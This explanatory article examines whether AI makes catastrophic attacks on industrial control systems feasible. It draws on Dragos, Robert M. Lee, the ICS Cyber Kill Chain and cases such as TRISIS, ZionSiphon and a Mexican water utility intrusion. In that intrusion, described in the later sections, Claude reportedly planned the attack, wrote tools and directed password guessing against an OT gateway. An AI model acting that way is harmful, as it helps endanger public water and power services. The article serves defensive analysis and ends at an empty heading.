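# Why Robert M. Lee and other industrial security specialists doubt that AI enables catastrophic infrastructure attacks

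## Industrial control systems and the specialists who defend them

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as a water utility's pumps or a substation's circuit breakers. The part of OT that runs an industrial process is called an industrial control system (ICS). Robert M. Lee heads Dragos, an American company that defends these systems, and writes courses for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. He and other specialists doubt that artificial intelligence makes it easy to cause a disaster at a power grid or a chemical plant just by making malicious code easier to write. They say an attacker still has to reach the control system, understand the physical process it runs, and design the attack for that particular site.

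In his written testimony to a Senate committee, *The Industrial Cyber Threat Landscape*, Lee (2018) called the threat to infrastructure "far worse than people realize but not as bad as they want to imagine". Judging either half of that remark requires knowing roughly how a control system works.

### One control loop in a water plant

Suppose a water plant has to keep a storage tank about three-quarters full. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or breakers. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level that the engineers have chosen. If the water is too low, the PLC starts a pump, then stops it when a new reading shows that the water has reached the set point. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its 2023 guide to OT security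 that these loops run continuously, with each cycle taking from milliseconds to minutes, and that plants sometimes nest them, so that a value from one loop determines the set point of another.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) acts on the readings it receives, even if they are false. In January 2024, a hacktivist group posted a video of itself tampering with the tanks of two Texas water authorities. Lee (2024) writes in *Securing Operational Technology* that the intruders appeared to have changed the level indicators, and the pumps came on.

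Operators usually monitor and adjust the loop through a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI), which shows the state of the process and lets them change a set point. A utility with wells and tanks across a county adds SCADA, software that gathers readings from all the sites and lets operators supervise and control them from one place. Engineers program and configure the PLC from a separate computer, the engineering workstation. An intruder at the HMI can do roughly what an operator can, while an intruder at the engineering workstation may be able to change the rules by which the loop runs.

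Some plants also have a safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit. NIST describes the best-known kind as typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from all other systems so that a fault in the ordinary controls could not disable it, though some newer products let it communicate with those controls. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion, not just a stoppage, would also have to defeat the safety system.

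OT borders on information technology (IT), the office systems for email, billing and personnel records. The NIST guide recommends separating the two networks with firewalls and a buffer zone, so that no traffic passes directly between them, and giving people who use both a separate account for each. Practice falls well short of this. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reported poor separation of IT and OT in 81 percent of the company's assessments.

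OT also stays in use for ten to fifteen years, sometimes longer, according to NIST, compared with three to five for office equipment. It is harder to update, because a plant may have to schedule an outage weeks ahead and test every software update before installing it, so known flaws stay unpatched for a long time. Lee told the House in 2024 that many OT systems run for years between rounds of maintenance, and that some components cannot be switched off at all.

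He made another point at that hearing that weakens the skeptics' case. Twenty years earlier, he said, two facilities in the same industry had little in common, so it was hard to build an attack that would work at more than one of them. Since then, industry has moved to common software, network protocols and plant designs. If every site needs its own engineering, an attacker's work multiplies with the number of targets. Standard equipment reduces the work needed for each additional target, and it was doing so before anyone worried about language models.

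### The ICS Cyber Kill Chain

The skeptics' reasoning draws heavily on a model that Lee published with Michael Assante, who led the SANS work on industrial control and had earlier been chief security officer of the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) adapts a model that three Lockheed Martin analysts devised in 2011 for office networks. A kill chain is the series of steps an intruder has to complete, and defenders can stop the attack at any of them. Assante and Lee kept the original steps as a first stage and added a second.

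Stage 1 is the intrusion. The attacker studies the target, prepares a tool or picks a weak point, gets in, and sets up a channel for sending commands and extracting data. The attacker then spends a longer period moving around the network, collecting documents and credentials, and hiding the traces. Assante and Lee class all of this as espionage. Stage 1 ends when the attacker has compromised the security of the control system and can go further.

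Stage 2 is the attack on the process, and it has three phases. In the first, development and tuning, the attacker uses stolen data to build a capability for one control system and one intended effect, normally out of the defender's sight. In the second, validation, the attacker tests the capability on similar or identical equipment, which may require acquiring the physical hardware if the intended effect is serious. In the third, the attacker delivers the capability to the site and carries out the attack.

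An attacker who succeeds in the first stage can still fail in the second, because the two require different knowledge. A stolen password gives access to an account, but not knowledge of how a particular pump, pipe and tank behave together, or which alarm will send an engineer out to look. Assante and Lee argued that each control system depends on the process it runs and the decisions of the engineers who built it, so an attacker needs extensive knowledge to produce a chosen effect rather than a random one. They therefore expected a considerable lag between the stages. They considered it much easier to knock a control system out of service than to manipulate the process as planned or to keep the ability to attack again, and they held that significant harm, such as predictable destruction of equipment, requires manipulation.

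"The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain" lists several exceptions to its two-stage model. An attacker can skip stage 1 if the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet. An intruder can upset sensitive equipment by accident, merely by scanning the network for devices. If the safety system is on the same network as the ordinary controls, defeating both takes much less work. Much of the engineering information needed for stage 2 is also stored on office networks or with suppliers, where an intruder can copy it during stage 1. The attacker must still turn those drawings and configuration files into a working understanding of the plant, and the dispute over AI is largely about whether software can now do that.

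The 2015 paper is thin evidence, since it was written to help defenders think and rests on two cases. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, went through both stages. Havex, an espionage campaign, gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years without any documented move to stage 2. Assante and Lee themselves remark that spying is often worth more to an attacker than destruction, so the people behind Havex may already have had what they wanted. The case therefore doesn't prove that the second stage was too hard.

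### Access, disruption and catastrophe

Public debate tends to conflate three different events. Access means that an outsider is inside a control network. Disruption means that a process stops or misbehaves for a while. A catastrophic attack causes deaths, lasting damage to equipment, or a long and widespread loss of an essential service. In his 2018 testimony, Lee complained that a single phishing email sent to a nuclear station's office network was enough to produce headlines about mass death. He called it "nonsensical" to equate even access to industrial networks with such chaos.

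Investigators often find that intruders have gained access to a system without disrupting it. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a history of Stuxnet, warned Congress that such access can be hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack. Zetter (2025) explained in *Fully Operational* that spies and saboteurs start with much the same tools, and that one can turn into the other at short notice. Lee, who testified beside Zetter, described a Chinese state intrusion at the municipal light and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The utility discovered the intrusion and had it removed, and Lee mentioned no interruption to power or water.

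Disruption is common too, and most of it has little to do with sabotage by states. Lee told the same hearing that criminals carry out thousands of attacks on industrial organizations every year, of which around 75 percent cause some disruption and around 25 percent a full shutdown. Many of these attacks require no process knowledge. Colonial Pipeline shut its own 5,500-mile fuel line for nearly a week in 2021 because it feared that ransomware on its office network might spread to the controls. Cases like this are the hardest to reconcile with a step-by-step progression from access to catastrophe, because the attackers never had to learn how a pipeline works, and a shutdown that broad would count as catastrophic if it lasted long enough. Zetter made the related point that attacks can cause deaths indirectly, for instance when a hospital loses electricity.

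Lee said in July 2025 that the world enjoyed relative calm, with few high-consequence attacks, but that many in his profession were sadly awaiting the first direct loss of life. He added that the United States was "not prepared for a large-scale attack on critical operational technology". Zetter attributed the absence of worse attacks to restraint, arguing that hostile states no doubt had the most dangerous capabilities but had so far chosen not to use them. The skeptics put more weight on the difficulty of such attacks. The record of few catastrophes fits both explanations, so it cannot by itself show that engineering difficulty holds attackers back. The distinction matters for AI because a tool that makes attacks easier makes no difference to a state that can already carry them out but chooses not to, while it could greatly help a group that wants to attack but lacks the ability.

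### Robert M. Lee, Dragos and SANS

Lee came to industrial security from cyber offense and intelligence. He trained at the US Air Force Academy, became a cyber warfare officer and spent most of his military career on assignment to the National Security Agency (NSA), where he built a team to find state groups breaking into industrial networks undetected. Lee says the experience taught him that security agencies and companies report on the networks where they collect data and cannot see what happens on others, especially those in industrial plants. He left for the private sector and founded Dragos with two colleagues from that NSA mission.

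Lee's reputation rests largely on his work as one of the lead investigators of a cyberattack that cut power to roughly 230,000 customers in Ukraine on December 23, 2015. It was the first publicly known cyberattack to cause a blackout. Assante worked on the case with him. The program of SANS Institute's *SANS European ICS Security Summit* (2016), where the two presented their analysis, stresses that malware enabled the attack but did not cause the outage. Lee has since repeatedly distinguished between the tool that gets an attacker in and whatever opens the breakers.

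Lee is a SANS Fellow who wrote its course on monitoring and incident response for control systems (ICS515) and is the lead author of its course on threat intelligence, according to SANS's *Robert M. Lee*. By 2018 he had taught more than 2,000 students. The SANS ICS program also publishes papers, including the one on the kill chain, and a list of five security controls drawn from an analysis of known industrial attacks. Lee regularly cites that list as proof that defense is possible. Since 2025 he has also worked part-time as an Army National Guard officer on a national plan for responding to OT incidents.

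Dragos sells OT monitoring software that shows plant owners which devices are on their networks and alerts them to possible attacks. It also sells threat intelligence and help during incidents. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) is the ninth edition of its best-known publication, an annual survey of threats. The data come from the company's own platform, incident response cases, consulting work and research on attackers. Few outside firms have seen inside as many industrial networks as Dragos has, but its customers are not a random sample of the world's plants, and people outside the company cannot check most of the cases.

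Dragos places a threat group in stage 2 of the kill chain once the group is doing reconnaissance, development or testing inside operational technology (OT) to learn how a process works. A group can therefore reach "Stage 2" in a Dragos report without having disrupted anything.

Dragos sells monitoring and profits when plant owners fear intruders, so it has little reason to play down a threat. To that extent, its skepticism about AI-enabled catastrophe deserves more credit than its warnings. But Dragos also profits from the belief that industrial networks are very different from other networks and need specialists, and that belief is a major part of the skeptical case. SANS is not an independent check on it, because Lee writes SANS courses and cites SANS controls to Congress, and a Dragos sales paper uses the same controls, together with the Year in Review, to promote the company's platform.

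Robert M. Lee's remarks are harder to attribute because he has a colleague with a similar name, Rob T. Lee. On November 4, 2026, Dragos (2026) announced that Rob T. Lee had joined as its first Chief AI Officer, reporting to Robert M. Lee. Rob T. Lee had spent more than 25 years at SANS, most recently as its Chief AI Officer, and is known mainly for digital forensics and incident response. When he joined Dragos, he said he was concerned with how plants should use AI themselves, since a water plant, unlike an office, cannot let an AI agent make a mistake and then undo it. Both men served in the Air Force and with the NSA, and both taught for SANS. SANS Institute's *Defense is Doable* (2025), an article on Robert M. Lee's testimony, calls him "Rob Lee" in its closing lines, so a remark credited to Rob Lee of SANS may belong to either man.

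## Why the specialists say code is not the main barrier

Lee made the core of this argument years before AI-written malware became a concern. In Scientific American's *Is the Power Grid Getting More Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks?* (2017), he repeated a joke that industrial specialists tell about security testers who arrive with long lists of software flaws. Someone gives the tester full access at the terminal and says, "Now make the lights blink." In TechTarget's *Dragos' Robert Lee discusses latest ICS threats, hacking back* (2018), he said that he and others had tried this with testers, who failed. He explained that access is "just the beginning of the discussion" in a control system, whereas in office IT it is the hard part, because an intruder who reaches a machine full of sensitive data can take the data.

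Lee added that such an attack is "extremely doable" and that some adversaries know exactly how to carry it out. His claim is therefore that few people have the ability. The main obstacles in his remarks and those of his Dragos colleagues are access, knowledge of the industrial process and site-specific engineering. Writing the malicious code is a separate task that worries them less.

### Three barriers and the attacks that crossed them

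The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid shows how long it can take to gain access. Lee told Scientific American that attackers spied on industrial companies across the energy sector one year, got into industrial environments the next, and then caused the blackouts of 2015 and 2016. The first outage came roughly two years after the first spying, although Lee was describing several campaigns together, not one team's schedule.

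Once inside, the attackers took over the control software at three power companies in two ways. According to *Defending the Things that Make all the Things Work*, an unsigned set of slides on industrial security, they tailored one method to the SCADA software, while the other used ordinary remote-administration tools and worked whatever software the utility ran. The second method poses a problem for the skeptics, because an intruder who controls an operator's screen can use the controls that engineers have already built. The power came back within hours.

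Access now looks like the weakest of the three barriers. Lee argued in 2018 that attackers have to complete every step undetected, while defenders need to catch only one, but this is little help if nobody is watching. *2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*, a slide briefing (Lee, 2026), says 56 percent of organizations have no view of their OT networks, based on Dragos's tests, exercises and incident work. In 73 percent of Dragos's incident cases, intruders had exploited remote-access systems or reused credentials for them.

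Process knowledge is harder to steal than code. Stuxnet's builders had to know how centrifuges fail as well as how to reach the controllers that drive them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports on a survey by the Russian security company Kaspersky of incidents in the second quarter of 2026. In one, an intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system by misusing its valves, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, as Help Net Security points out, but knowing which command will wreck a compressor requires knowledge of refrigeration engineering.

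However, the outlet infers that knowledge from the damage, and damage can also be accidental. Lee described a case in 2017 in which a skilled intruder who was only gathering intelligence disrupted a sensitive system by mistake. This caused visible destruction and nearly caused several casualties, and investigators took about a month to realize that it had been a failed spying operation. The need for process knowledge protects less against attackers who blunder or don't care what happens.

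The best case for the third barrier, site-specific engineering, is TRISIS, malware that attackers deployed in 2017 against the safety system of an oil and gas facility in Saudi Arabia. Jimmy Wylie, the Dragos analyst who led the company's work on the sample, describes the attack in *Understanding ICS Malware* (2025). The attackers put several versions of the malware on the site's workstations during the intrusion. The safety controllers malfunctioned, the site shut down more than once, and analysts judged the malware the probable cause. Lee told TechTarget that whoever designed it "was intending to kill people". The attackers had access, specialized code and, if Lee is right, lethal intent, yet the result was repeated shutdowns. The multiple versions suggest that the attackers were doing the tuning and testing of stage 2 of the kill chain on a live plant. But if mistakes in that work saved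 the facility, a better-tested version might have succeeded.

Attackers have since found ways to reuse their engineering. For Industroyer2, a 2022 tool aimed at the Ukrainian grid, they recompiled the same program for each victim, according to the *Defending the Things that Make all the Things Work* slides. PIPEDREAM went further, and Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), which dates it to 2021, calls it the first reusable framework for attacking control systems. In the podcast episode *OT Under Threat*, Lee described it as "repeatable, reusable, and scalable across industries", with targets ranging from a drone's servo motor to a gas turbine. He warned that severe incidents, now rare, will become frequent if attacks begin to scale in this way. No public report ties PIPEDREAM to a disruption, so nobody outside the group that built it knows how much extra work each site would have required.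 Even with a tool that works on many kinds of controller, attackers still have to decide which commands to send.

The public record contains few measurements of how long the second stage takes, which is a real gap in the skeptics' argument that it is slow. The builders of Stuxnet, TRISIS and PIPEDREAM have published no schedules, so any figure for how long those attacks took is an outsider's estimate.

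### What Dragos counts as ICS malware

Dragos applies the term "ICS malware" to very few programs, and the definition matters for judging what AI has produced. Wylie sets three tests:

- The software is ICS-capable, meaning that it contains functions for navigating, altering or retrieving information from industrial networks, devices or software.
- Its designers intended it to harm OT.
- It works well enough to cause adverse effects there.

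Ordinary ransomware that encrypts Windows computers in a control room fails the first test, even though it may stop production. A tool that security testers build to probe controllers fails the second, and broken malware fails the third. Analysts rarely have complete evidence, so Dragos treats each answer as an intelligence assessment with a level of confidence. In June 2025 Wylie counted nine programs that passed: Stuxnet, Havex, BlackEnergy2, CRASHOVERRIDE, TRISIS, Industroyer2, PIPEDREAM, Fuxnet and FrostyGoop.

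Wylie counts espionage as an adverse effect, which is why Havex is on the list, so not all nine ICS malware programs are destructive. The count also omits ransomware and the abuse of legitimate tools, which Wylie says are no less serious threats. An attacker who can wreck compressors through the plant's own controls doesn't need specialized malware. If attackers often manage without such code, AI that can write it changes less than one might fear, but the scarcity of ICS malware is also less reassuring than it seems.

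### ZionSiphon

On April 16, 2026, the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware written to raise chlorine to dangerous levels at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. An error in the code that checks for an Israeli target makes the malware delete itself, but Darktrace considered a working version capable of real damage, according to Help Net Security.

Wylie disagreed, writing in Dragos' *ZionSiphon* that correcting the targeting error would achieve little because the rest of the code was full of errors. The malware looks for Windows processes and folders that would indicate a desalination plant, but their names are all fictional, as are the paths of the configuration files it was supposed to use to change the chlorine dose. Wylie thought a language model had probably guessed them. He argued that to make the malware work, its developers would have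 to study desalination, water treatment and the particular plant they wanted to disrupt. He called this "easily months of effort" and thought it would likely require breaking into the victim's network to collect the information. Of the three tests, ZionSiphon passed only the one for malicious intent.

The invented names are the detail that best supports the skeptics' claim. A model can produce a plausible name for desalination software, but the malware has to match what is actually installed, and usually only someone who has seen the plant's computers knows that. ZionSiphon is not a clean test of the claim, though, because Dragos also found faults in its routines for spreading by USB stick and for self-destruction, which have nothing to do with water treatment. Its developers lacked skill in both programming and engineering, so nobody can tell which weakness would have stopped them first.

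The malware that analysts find is also a biased sample. CyberScoop's *Dragos*, a news report on the episode, described the malware as apparently the work of amateurs. Dragos analysts regularly find attack tools in public malware repositories, and many of those tools don't work. A competent group would try to keep its tools out of them. Failed AI-written malware is therefore easier to find than successful AI-written malware, and it is weak evidence of the best that attackers can do.

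### Rebuilding FrostyGoop with AI assistants

Wylie also tried to build such malware himself by making variants of FrostyGoop, which Dragos discovered in 2024 and linked to an attack that cut heating to hundreds of apartment buildings in Ukraine. The original uses Modbus, a simple and widely used protocol for communicating with industrial devices. In posts from late 2025, Wylie (2026) described spending a couple of months "arguing with Claude and Copilot", two AI coding assistants, to make one variant for Modbus and another for DNP3, a more complicated protocol common at electric and water utilities. He kept notes on what worked.

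He wanted to know how well the assistants understood industrial protocols and whether they lowered the barrier for an attacker. He also asked whether they saved time overall or solved some problems while creating others. If they failed, he wanted to know whether the cause was the model or the way he was using it.

Wylie presented the results in February 2026 at S4x26, an industrial security conference in Miami. According to IIoT World, a trade site whose staff attended and used AI tools to help summarize the talks, the assistants sped up development but struggled with the details of DNP3. A person still had to build a test setup, understand the target system and engineer the attack for it. The site concluded that AI made the work faster without lowering the expertise required.

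That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support. Wylie is among the world's most experienced analysts of this kind of malware, so his results show how much time an expert saves but little about what a novice could now attempt. A proper test would give the same task to people with different levels of skill, with and without the assistants. The tools also date from late 2025, and a better model, or the same model given the specification, might overcome their difficulty with a protocol's details. The need for a test setup and for knowledge of the target seems more likely to last, because it comes from the plant rather than the model.

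By August 2026 the US government was describing the coding barrier as much lower. In a joint advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. Drives & Controls' *Cyberattackers are using AI to find vulnerable Siemens PLCs, US warns* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools. They described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, which falls short of an attack on an industrial process. A skeptic can accept all of this, but it contradicts the claim that AI leaves the need for expertise untouched, at least for writing code.

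### SANS instructors on AI

SANS instructors teach the kill chain on which this argument rests, but their published statements on AI mostly concern other matters. In *It Was Never Just the Main Stage* (2026), a review of that year's SANS summit on industrial security, Tim Conway describes AI as both "a dependency and a risk" because data centers depend on vulnerable power and cooling systems, and staff feed operational data to unapproved tools. He does not discuss whether AI helps attackers overcome the engineering obstacles.

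In a SANS article on how plants should use AI in defense and maintenance, Dean Parsons, who teaches the monitoring course that Lee wrote, advises plants to put basic security controls first. Other SANS material tends to be more alarming. According to a session description on a SANS event page featuring Parsons, AI is making attacks faster and more complex, with OT "increasingly in scope". SANS (2026) also advertised an October webcast, sponsored by a security vendor, in which another instructor, Michael Hoffman, would discuss AI-enabled threats to control systems, including adaptive malware. None of this material sets out the three-barrier position on AI, which belongs to Lee and Dragos, so it would be wrong to attribute it to SANS.

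### Scale and the Polish grid

Lee also expects utilities to recover quickly from a successful attack. In 2017 he told Scientific American that a cyberattack on part of the US grid would cause an outage of hours, perhaps a day, "at most a week". Utilities already prepare for hurricanes and winter storms, and their crews know how to run equipment by hand without the computers. In 2018 he objected to testimony in Congress that nothing technical prevented a group of intruders from doing significant damage to the American grid. He said the intruders could have caused an hour's outage in Washington but could not have brought down the grid. He worried more about political overreaction to a half-hour blackout in the capital than about the collapse of the whole eastern network.

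Even then he saw the protection eroding, because companies were losing the staff to run equipment manually and were already standardizing their systems.

The attack on Poland on December 29, 2025 tested the argument. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident response team, lists wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers among the targets. CERT Polska (2026) counted 30 wind and solar sites and disclosed in August that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant. The attackers reached that plant through a private mobile network, a route investigators had not seen before. They disabled some of the devices that connect the sites to control centers, so operators could no longer monitor or control equipment, but no customer lost power.

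Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to ELECTRUM, the group it also blames for the Ukrainian blackouts. The attack did not cause an outage, despite the group's ten years of practice, and Dragos has offered two explanations. Lee gave one in his February 2026 briefing, where he credited the Polish grid. More than half of its generation came from coal and other thermal plants, only about a quarter was renewable, and strong lines connected it to its neighbors. The heavy spinning machinery in thermal plants stores energy, and this inertia slows changes in the grid's frequency when other generators drop out, which gives operators time to respond. Lee warned that grids with more renewables have less of this protection and more small sites for an attacker to enter.

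Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026) gives the other explanation. It says that access of this kind could lead to operational effects if the attackers learned more about specific site configurations or gained similar access to more sites at once. The first condition is the familiar barrier of site-specific engineering, but the second could bypass it, since an attacker who can crudely disable hundreds of similar sites may not need to understand any of them well. Dragos noted that operators often use standard configurations across many sites, which makes an attack repeatable.

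If the intruders could not have shut down generation at those sites, their ignorance of the sites limited the damage, and the grid's inertia was never tested. If they could have, the grid's inertia protected Polish customers, and the same intrusion might have gone worse in a country with a different mix of power plants.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows why the skeptics are unimpressed by better code. If an attack succeeds only when the attacker gains access, writes working code, understands the process and engineers the attack for the site, then its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The figures below are invented.

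| Case | Access | Code | Process knowledge | Site engineering | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 9% |
| AI improves code only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0027 | 24% |
| AI improves code and both kinds of knowledge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0243 | 91% |

Making code three times as likely to work triples the chance of success, from 9 in 10,000 to 27 in 10,000. Tripling either kind of knowledge would have the same effect, but code has less room to improve. Once it works 90 percent of the time, it can hardly get better, while each knowledge term could still rise tenfold from its starting point.

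The skeptics' argument tends to leave out the number of attempts, which the last column sets at a hundred, all independent. A small chance per attempt is reassuring only if attempts are few. Code that is easier to produce might encourage more groups to try, which would raise the overall risk even if no single group became much more capable. Real attempts are not independent, though. A state that is good at one step is usually good at the others, and a hundred amateurs may all fail for the same reason. Whoever wrote ZionSiphon, for example, failed by guessing at a plant they had never seen.

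The dispute is over which columns AI raises. Wylie's findings suggest that, in early 2026, AI mainly raised the second. If models can make sense of stolen plant documents, the third and fourth should rise as well.

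## What Lee and Dragos say AI has already changed

### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 an unidentified intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The utility was one target in a campaign against Mexican government bodies from December 2025 to February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and found that the intruder had relied on two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit asked Dragos to examine the water utility.

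Dragos analysts examined more than 350 artifacts for *AI in the Breach*, published in May. Most were malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and built the tools, while the GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Claude wrote all of the main tool, a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, and kept revising it as parts failed. The script's techniques were already public. Dragos estimated that building the tools took hours instead of the days or weeks it would once have taken.

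The intruder asked Claude for a broad survey of the office network and did not mention industrial equipment. On one server Claude found vNode, a gateway that passes data between industrial and office systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude rated the server a high-value target because of its link to critical national infrastructure and recommended attacking it. Claude then researched the product and directed two rounds of automated password guessing. Both failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

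Dragos concluded that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities", but that attackers need less OT knowledge of their own as the models get better at interpreting industrial protocols and recognizing industrial software. This intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of OT. "The AI provided it," the company wrote on the download page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*.

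The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Claude identified the gateway and its importance, but it obtained no information about how Monterrey's pumps and reservoirs behave. The episode belongs to stage 1 of the kill chain. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, therefore went too far when he told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that attackers "no longer need" specialized knowledge of industrial systems, since this is true only of finding the systems.

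The Monterrey intrusion doesn't give the skeptics much support either, because a password stopped the intruder before the engineering stage. Nobody knows what Claude would have done if the password had been weaker, but the intruder would have reached a screen built for controlling equipment, and one of the methods used against Ukraine's grid in 2015 needed little more than that.

The incident may matter most because it shows how AI can increase the number of people attacking industrial systems. Dragos pointed out that far more intruders specialize in office networks than in OT, and that AI now draws their attention to industrial equipment they would have overlooked. Most of them know nothing about water treatment, but they add to the number of attempted attacks.

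### Lee's statements in 2026

Early in 2026, Lee discussed AI mainly as something plants were installing too fast. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), written after the World Economic Forum's January meeting in Davos, he described companies moving AI into the control loop under pressure from boards and investors. He worried that an AI supplier might go out of business and leave a plant unable to run, and that plants would become too complex for anyone to work out why something had failed. His argument did not involve attackers using AI.

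Lee's emphasis was different at the OTCEP Forum, an OT security conference in Singapore, after Dragos had published its Monterrey analysis. In his slides, Lee says that the barrier between understanding ICS protocols and having working tools "has collapsed", and predicts more frequent incidents. According to Computer Weekly's *Singapore to hold CII boards accountable as AI reshapes OT threat landscape*, he told the forum that at least two governments had given non-state groups OT attack tools and the knowledge to use them. Within about a month, those groups had gone from defacing operator screens exposed to the internet to planting code in PLCs and altering their firmware. The article adds that experienced attackers with frontier AI models may be able to run thousands of operations at a time.

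The proxy groups' progress poses a problem for the skeptical case, even though Lee did not attribute it to AI. If a government can teach a group enough in a month to tamper with controllers, that expertise is scarce but not especially hard to transfer. A capable model might be able to teach some of it too.

On September 10, Lee gave a webinar that divided the history of OT attacks into eras, from decades of espionage, through PIPEDREAM and state-armed proxies, to a new "AI era". Dragos billed AI as the fastest shift yet and promised to explain what Monterrey "does and doesn't prove". It said Lee was drawing on non-public work with AI laboratories, which outsiders cannot check. A day later, the World Economic Forum published Lee's article *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026). The article largely repeated his argument from after Davos and added a passage on state groups studying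 industrial processes, but the danger he saw in AI was still hasty adoption. His emphasis therefore seems to depend on the audience as well as the date.

Taken literally, "has collapsed" means that coding is no longer a barrier. Wylie's experience doesn't support a claim that strong, since the assistants he used in late 2025 still struggled with the details of DNP3. However, Lee's remarks don't suggest that AI has removed the need for process knowledge or site-specific engineering, so they are consistent with the narrower skeptical view that AI makes intrusions and local disruptions more common but catastrophic attacks remain difficult.

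That reconciliation is an inference, though. Lee did not set a limit on what attackers could achieve with AI. More incidents also mean more chances for a serious accident like the failed spying operation he described in 2017.

### Control-loop mapping in the 2026 Year in Review

Dragos released its Year in Review on February 17, 2026, before it or Gambit had published anything about Monterrey. Its main finding was that several groups, some with state links, had begun to collect the process knowledge that skeptics regard as a barrier. Dragos (2026) reported that VOLTZITE, a group that overlaps with the Chinese operation Volt Typhoon, got into US pipeline operations through cellular gateways and then reached engineering workstations. There it extracted configuration files and alarm data and investigated what would make the process shut down. Dragos therefore moved the group up to stage 2 of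 the kill chain. Another group, AZURITE, stole network diagrams, alarm data and process information in several countries.

KAMACITE, which breaks into networks for the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts, scanned industrial devices in the United States from March to July 2025. It looked for operator screens, meters, remote gateways and the drives that control motor speed. Together, these make up most of a control loop. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, Dragos found no evidence that the scanning led to a break-in.

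Help Net Security overstates the case when it concludes that mapping of this kind "removes a key barrier" because attackers no longer have to guess how a process behaves. In the water plant described earlier, the stolen files might reveal the tank's set point and the level at which an alarm sounds. They would not necessarily show what happens to the pipes if someone stops two pumps at once, so an attacker would still have to test that. But the files do contain the facts that ZionSiphon's developers had to invent, and an AI model given those files would have real data to work from.

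Dragos did not attribute the mapping to AI. In the press release, Lee mentioned AI only as a technology that would create "exponentially greater blind spots" at plants without monitoring. None of the eight lessons in SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* concerns attackers using AI. In the first lesson, SANS argues that disruption becomes "a question of timing rather than capability" when nobody notices the mapping. For the most advanced groups, that is closer to Zetter's view that hostile states are holding back than to the view that engineering stops them. SANS also notes that many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 never touched a controller, because the attackers hit the servers and login systems that operators depend on.

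### How much the lack of sightings shows

In its Monterrey analysis, Dragos criticized the "fear and hype" around autonomous AI that compromises and disrupts infrastructure. It said its investigations showed that this level of capability was "not currently observed" among attackers on industrial systems.

The obvious objection is that few operators monitor their OT networks. The Year in Review estimates that fewer than 10 percent of OT networks worldwide have monitoring, according to Help Net Security, and Lee told the Singapore forum that about 95 percent of the world was not looking into its OT networks. Dragos's web summary of the same review says 30 percent of networks have visibility. The figures may measure different things, but even by the highest, most networks are unwatched.

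Autonomous attacks are more likely to go unnoticed when few networks are monitored. Suppose five such attacks hit networks chosen at random, and monitoring always catches them. If 10 percent of networks have monitoring, the chance that all five go unnoticed is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. If 30 percent have it, the chance falls to 17 percent. Real monitoring misses some attacks, so both chances would be higher.

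Even a plant that notices something wrong may not identify it as an attack. Dragos found that 30 percent of its incident response cases in 2025 began with unexplained operational problems, and that 82 percent of organizations had no clear criteria for when such problems should lead to a cyber investigation. In his February briefing, *Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*, Lee (2026) pointed out that VOLTZITE's theft of configuration files looks like ordinary troubleshooting. Recognizing AI's involvement is harder still, because a record of commands on a plant network may not show whether a person or a model chose them. Investigators could establish Claude's role at Monterrey because Gambit had recovered so much of the campaign's material.

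Dragos can reply that sensors are only one of its sources, and that it learned of Monterrey from another company. A catastrophic attack would be hard to miss even without monitoring, although investigators might take it for an accident at first. So the lack of sightings is fairly good evidence that AI has not yet caused an industrial disaster, but poor evidence about whether attackers have used it for quiet intrusions or preparation. Lee made much the same criticism of plant owners in Singapore when he said they were "feeling very confident about the lack of things they see".

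### Dragos tests an AI model on its own software

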